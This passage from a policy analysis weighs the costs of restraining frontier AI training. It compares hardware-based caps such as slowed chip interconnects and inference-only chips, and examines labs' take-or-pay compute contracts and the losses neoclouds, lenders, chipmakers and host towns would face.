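Hardware limits would add a substantial delay. Scher and Thiergart favor restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry customers' text but not the corrections that chips exchange during training. A single group of 128 H100s would need more than 800 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could restrict connections this way with minor changes to existing technology, but they count advances in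 distributed training, which spreads one run across separate groups of chips, among the main difficulties for verification.

Text inference would lose little, because it hardly uses the cluster-wide network. Groups that are too small could still hamper it, since DeepSeek spread each copy of its model over 144 chips. The owner could no longer rent out the cluster for large simulations. A violator would have to restore the connections before training again, which inspectors at a large site would easily notice. Once the rule ended, the owner could lawfully restore them, so most of the $2.4 billion would not be lost.

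Chips that can run models but not train them would make a restriction harder to undo, because a violator would have to obtain other chips before starting, which could take many months. The owner would lose the chance to train for as long as the chips lasted. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies that need early development, so the chips could not help with a rule adopted in the next year.

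A limit on total capacity might instead make existing owners' clusters more valuable, as a ban on building data centers might, while chipmakers and companies with planned sites would lose out. The time a violator needs to complete a banned run would stay the same rather than shrink each year. With the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about 22 days. If that capacity grew fourfold in a year, the run would take five or six. To lengthen the time, a government would have to remove chips or let them wear out without replacing them. Removing half would double the time but also halve the capacity.

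| Approach | Value of an existing cluster | Time a violator needs at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware with monitoring | Highest, less a small cost for monitoring | About a month |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Keeps most inference income and can return to training after the rule | About a month, plus the time to restore the network |
| Chips that only run models | Loses training for good | The time to obtain other chips, plus the run |
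| Limit on total capacity | May rise through scarcity | About a month, but no shorter in later years |

Slow links look like the best compromise for a rule that lasts several years. For a pause of a few months, installing and removing them might take up too much of that time, so flexible hardware with auditors would make more sense.

### When easy reversal is an advantage

Many supporters of pacing want restraint to be easy to undo. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he thinks would be a blunder if development later resumed in a worse position. Under pacing, a government sets the speed of development and adjusts it as security improves or risks grow. The government can speed development up again only if the clusters can still train models.

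The government may also have misjudged the danger. IFP recommends policies that bring benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. With flexible hardware, a mistaken one-year rule costs the owner in the example $0.6 billion. A required permanent conversion would cost five times as much, and lifting the rule wouldn't bring the money back. A government that knows it can correct a mistake cheaply can also act earlier, on weaker evidence.

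International rivalry is another reason to keep chips that can train. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States can slow down alone for a while because it could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Flexible clusters could start training within days or weeks of a decision to do so, but a country that had made its chips useless for training would have to buy new ones while its rival caught up.

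The same readiness is more dangerous under a long treaty. Astral Codex Ten points out that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 after its suspension in 2023, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI treaty could leave both sides with huge numbers of chips serving customers, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". If the treaty collapsed, both sides could immediately use those chips for training, and AI could advance faster than if nobody had ever paused. To prevent this, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could keep the excess chips after a breakdown. Owners would then risk losing everything, which would lower V1 from the day the treaty took effect.

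A treaty could instead require 90 days' notice before anyone withdrew, giving the other side time to negotiate or prepare. Inspectors would have to stay until the last day, because Abilene alone could finish nearly three training runs of 10²⁷ operations each in those 90 days.

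## Who would still lose money, and would they oppose restraint?

Repurposing can keep a cluster busy, but if the cluster earns less than before, someone loses money. The company that runs the chips often rents them from a second company, which bought them with a third company's money. The contracts between these companies determine who bears the loss.

### What the labs have promised to pay

Two compute figures circulated in September 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave a total for Anthropic, and Parekh's *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026) compared it with the roughly $750 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute through 2030. The figures measure different things. Reporters reached Anthropic's total by adding up announced deals, some of which run for about ten years. OpenAI's figure is a forecast,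 up from $665 billion earlier in the year, and the company could lower it for any capacity it has not yet contracted.

The payments a lab must make whatever happens are a better guide to its losses. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by KSL about a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, gives the main terms of those deals.

| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
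|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it owes any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, it owes any shortfall |
| SpaceX (through xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Apparently more flexible |

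Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. That matches the share Anthropic describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

Totals based on the public version of the prospectus, filed in October, are higher. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives up to $750 billion including chip leases, and Mowshowitz gives about $800 billion.

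The Google and Amazon agreements are take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. If a lab promises to spend $10 billion a year and uses only $6 billion of computing, it still owes the other $4 billion. The lab will owe this money whether or not it keeps training, so the future payment works like a sunk cost and is no reason to continue. It can still bankrupt a company whose revenue falls.

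Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $31 billion a year over the terms of the contracts. If the Broadcom leases last five years, as the leases for Anthropic's own planned data centers do, they add another $32 billion a year. The total of $63 billion is almost as much as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. (Actual payments will probably start lower and rise.) But most customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue.

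Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough for about two years of those payments. If total spending on inference stayed flat under a cap, as the price studies suggest it might in the short run, Anthropic could keep paying for a while. But the payments rise every year, and Anthropic would have trouble meeting them if it had counted on rapid growth to cover them.

Anthropic would also have more computing to resell than the 2025 estimates implied. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D, which would make R&D 80% of its compute spending. But the $9.7 billion may already include serving customers. Forlini puts all compute spending in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, and Anthropic is unlikely to have spent more in the first. In that case R&D took 75%. A 15% cap would therefore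 free 55 to 60 percentage points of Anthropic's compute rather than 41. If the company divided the freed compute among all permitted uses in proportion to their current shares, it would have to sell 2.9 to 3.4 times as much inference as it does now, rather than twice as much.

Anthropic's software should help it make the switch. According to Forlini, the company spent years building a system that assigns work to four families of chips across several clouds, so it could run customers' requests on whichever chips handled them most cheaply.

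A lab with too much computing capacity could also cancel contracts. It would probably drop the SpaceX deals first because they are the easiest to leave. Forlini says those deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October. SpaceX would then have to find new tenants when other labs had spare capacity. A cap on Anthropic's training could therefore cost SpaceX more than it costs Anthropic, even if SpaceX trained nothing itself.

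### Clouds and their lenders

The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are the best protected because they collect minimum payments from the labs, have many other customers, and can run AI in their own products. But all three have also invested in Anthropic, and losses on those investments would offset some of their income from renting out computing capacity. The minimum payments are worth little if the lab can't make them.

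Neoclouds face more re-leasing risk, the risk that when a rental contract ends, the next customer will pay less or there won't be one. KBRA considers this risk central for anyone lending against AI chips, because a chip that works perfectly can still lose customers to newer ones that do more computing per watt or support newer software.

CoreWeave, for example, has $72 billion in liabilities and leases data centers for 15 years or more, but rents the capacity to customers for shorter terms, according to reports summarized in Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). Suppose a neocloud leases a building for 15 years at $100 million a year. Its first customer signs a five-year contract, and the rent leaves $130 million a year to cover the lease after the costs of chips and staff. If later customers leave only $65 million a year, the neocloud makes $150 million in the first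 five years and loses $350 million in the next ten.

A one-year cap would affect only the contracts that ended during that year, so a neocloud with long contracts and reliable customers might lose little money. A longer cap would affect more renewals. Repurposing protects neoclouds only to the extent that other customers will rent the chips at prices that cover the debt.

Much of the neoclouds' trouble began without any restriction on training. Parekh reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. In October one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%, and bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default. Its chief executive called the market moves irrational. If frontier training were restricted now, neoclouds would no doubt blame the restriction for losses that were already coming.

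### Who gets paid first

In June, two asset managers set up a company to lease some of its Google chips to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, so if the company defaulted, much of the lenders' loss could fall on Broadcom.

If market rents for such chips halved, the lenders would lose nothing at first, because Anthropic would still owe the rent set in its lease. Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss, since the company would pay more for the chips than they earned.

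If Anthropic defaulted, the lenders would have first claim on the proceeds from selling the chips, ahead of the leasing company's shareholders. If none of the debt had been repaid and the chips sold for $15 billion, the lenders would be $20 billion short. Broadcom would cover at least $14 billion of that, and possibly all of it, depending on which part of the debt ranked first. Lenders without a guarantee would bear any remaining loss.

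Repurposing protects everyone in this chain by giving Anthropic a way to earn the money it needs for rent. The lenders are the safest, and they would probably object to a cap only if they thought it would make the lab fail.

More people could soon have a financial stake in AI chips. In an interview with the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, Larry Fink of BlackRock suggested bundling loans for AI chips into securities, as banks do with car loans and mortgages, according to 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO芬克：收紧AI监管或拖累美国经济，冻结数据中心建设是错棋* (2026). Fink estimated that the United States alone is $7 trillion to $9 trillion short of the AI investment it needs. If pension funds bought these securities, falling chip rents would hurt savers, and opponents of restraint could then argue on behalf of retirees as well as technology companies.

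### Chipmakers and builders

Nvidia makes its money from sales, and repurposing existing chips would reduce demand for new ones. A lab that moves a million chips from research to serving customers has less reason to buy another million. The guarantees that Nvidia and Broadcom have given to lenders add to their potential losses, because the companies would have to pay when used chips were cheap and new orders were scarce.

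A chipmaker would mostly lose future sales. TSMC's existing factories would lose some value if AI orders fell, but they can also make chips for phones and other computers.

Builders are in a similar position. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has $430 billion in contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion in capital to earn it, Parekh reports. It has not finished any data centers. The neocloud Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned for nearly 500,000. If their customers stopped ordering capacity, both companies would lose most of the business they expected, and finding new work for existing clusters would not replace it.

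The loss to society is smaller than the companies' lost revenue, because the workers, steel and electricity that would have gone into new data centers can go elsewhere. Electricians can move to other projects faster than developers can repurpose a half-built campus. But a company that has hired and borrowed for ten years of growth would still lose money.

### Host communities and abandoned sites

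A town with a running data center would probably notice little change if the machines switched from training to inference. The building would use about as much power and employ about as many people. Places that tax the equipment might collect less revenue if the owner delayed buying new chips.

Parekh cites reports that more than 1,000 communities have tried to restrict AI infrastructure this year, and a University of Pennsylvania poll in which over 60% of Americans oppose new data centers in their area. This opposition counts against marcom's claim that every new data center creates a constituency against slowing down, since some create a constituency in favor of slowing down.

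Some sites might have no second use, especially half-finished ones in remote places. Clearing them should be cheap compared with building them. If a 100-megawatt site has a million square feet of buildings and demolition costs $15 a square foot, demolishing them would cost $15 million. The roughly 750 AI racks that such a site can power cost over $2 billion new. Removing batteries, fuel tanks and coolant would add to the clearing cost, but the owner could sell the copper and much of the electrical equipment.

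The owner might be bankrupt by then, leaving the town with an empty building. Before wind and solar developers build, many American states require them to set money aside for removal, and towns could ask the same of data center developers.

Power lines and substations are a more expensive problem. If a utility builds them for a data center that then closes, other customers may have to pay for them. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This moves the risk from households to the data center.

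### What Huang and Fink objected to

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Larry Fink both spoke out against slowing AI this fall, but they were opposing different things.

Huang was answering Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called for pacing frontier development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the steps Amodei proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to get authoritarian ones to join. None of these steps would ban building data centers.

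In an interview that month, Huang called for developing AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He also put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

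Repurposing data centers wouldn't answer Huang's objection, because it doesn't depend on their going to waste. If he is right that the danger is zero, a slowdown would be a mistake even if it cost little. He also has an interest in selling the next generation of chips, though that doesn't make him wrong about the risk.

Fink was opposing a halt to construction. In October he warned that a moratorium would bring a recession because "so much of our economy is based on the build-out of this capex" (capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment), as quoted in Compute Forecast's *BlackRock's Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). In a Nikkei interview reported on December 1, he went further and warned that tighter AI regulation could cause a recession. But he was speaking amid speculation about limits on data centers after the midterm elections, and he again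 singled out a construction freeze as the mistake.

Fink also told Nikkei that a freeze would keep AI expensive to use. A cap on training would lower prices, at least at first, because the freed chips would serve customers. The two rules would therefore affect most of the industry differently.

| Group | One-year cap on training | Halt to building |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Have to resell computing they bought for research | Keep training, with little new capacity |
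| Hyperscalers | Collect minimum payments, but other rents may fall | Gain on running sites, lose on planned ones |
| Neoclouds | Lose when contracts come up for renewal | Gain on running sites, but can't fill orders for new ones |
| Lenders | Safe while tenants can pay | Most exposed on half-built sites |
| Chipmakers | Lose some orders to freed chips | Lose most orders except replacements |
| Builders | Lose work if customers cancel | Lose most of their data center work |
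| Host communities | See little change | Get no new sites, and no new taxes or nuisance |

### Who might gain

Huang said the AI leaders calling for a slowdown must have ulterior reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). One possible reason is money, since an agreement that bound every lab would let them all spend less on competing with each other. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, writes that a coordinated slowdown could ease financial pressure on the labs, but finds no public evidence that this motivated the calls.

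Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts limit the financial relief it would get from restraint, because it would still owe rent on chips it stopped using for research. It would save money mainly on contracts it can cancel and capacity it has not yet ordered. It also doesn't look desperate for money, with $131 billion in hand and, by Mowshowitz's account, positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

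A second possible reason is to keep out competitors. Whether restraint would do this depends on the rule. A percentage cap would preserve the leaders' advantage. At the end of 2025, a 15% cap would have left Anthropic about 180,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities work, while a startup with 50,000 in total could have used only 7,500. Under a flat limit of 100,000 per company, Anthropic would have had to cut back sharply, and the startup could have carried on as before. Reporting and auditing would burden small companies more under either rule, unless the government exempted them.

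Labs also have a lot to lose. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to fall behind its rivals if it fails at this. A cap on capabilities R&D would restrict that work. Anthropic supports pacing the whole industry but refuses to do most of that pacing alone. It may be willing to accept the losses if its rivals do too, or it may want credit for supporting a rule it doesn't expect to see.

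### How strong would the opposition be?

The total loss is a poor guide to the strength of the opposition. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A loss of $3.4 billion spread over the American population is $10 a person, and few people would write to Congress over $10. If five companies share the same loss, each loses $680 million and can justify a large lobbying budget.

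Marcom's political claim is therefore right about some owners, even if repurposing keeps total losses small. A fall in rents that would barely affect a hyperscaler could bankrupt a heavily indebted neocloud. Chipmakers and builders would have reason to oppose restraint even if every existing cluster stayed fully used. The labs' response is harder to predict, and most lenders would have little reason to get involved unless the labs or neoclouds stopped paying.

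Compensation could win over some opponents. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion for closing nuclear plants early, partly to cover investments they had made when the government was still promising longer lifetimes. A government could similarly pay owners of AI clusters for the gap between V0 and V1. In the earlier example of a $10 billion cluster with 60% of its time sold at half price, that gap is $0.6 billion for one year.

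Owners would have a strong incentive to exaggerate V0, since it depends on profits from models nobody has trained, and they might build more if they expected compensation. A government could limit both problems by paying only for equipment ordered before it announced the rule, and by basing the equipment's value on market rents instead of companies' forecasts. It could also compensate owners by renting some of the freed chips for safety research. None of this would satisfy Nvidia, because governments rarely compensate companies for orders that customers never placed.

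Phasing a rule in would be cheaper. Suppose a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and its total compute is growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has been. If the rule froze the amount used for capabilities instead of cutting it, the share would fall to 16% within a year without the lab reassigning any chips. The lab would have to find other uses for all its new chips or order fewer of them, but it could plan for that, sign up customers and cancel contracts where possible. The rule would be weaker, though, because capabilities research would continue on as many chips as before.

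Many governments have reasons to back frontier AI that are unrelated to protecting chip owners. A government that fears a recession will want spending on data centers to continue, even if the existing ones are doing well. Officials may also expect future models to raise productivity in ways that existing models can't.

Rivalry with China is another reason to oppose restraint. A country that switches its clusters from training to serving customers keeps the income but may lose its lead in the most capable models. Repurposing helps with this only by shortening the time the country would need to resume training. Amodei's proposal to involve authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" addresses the worry more directly, but it depends on verification that rival countries don't yet have.
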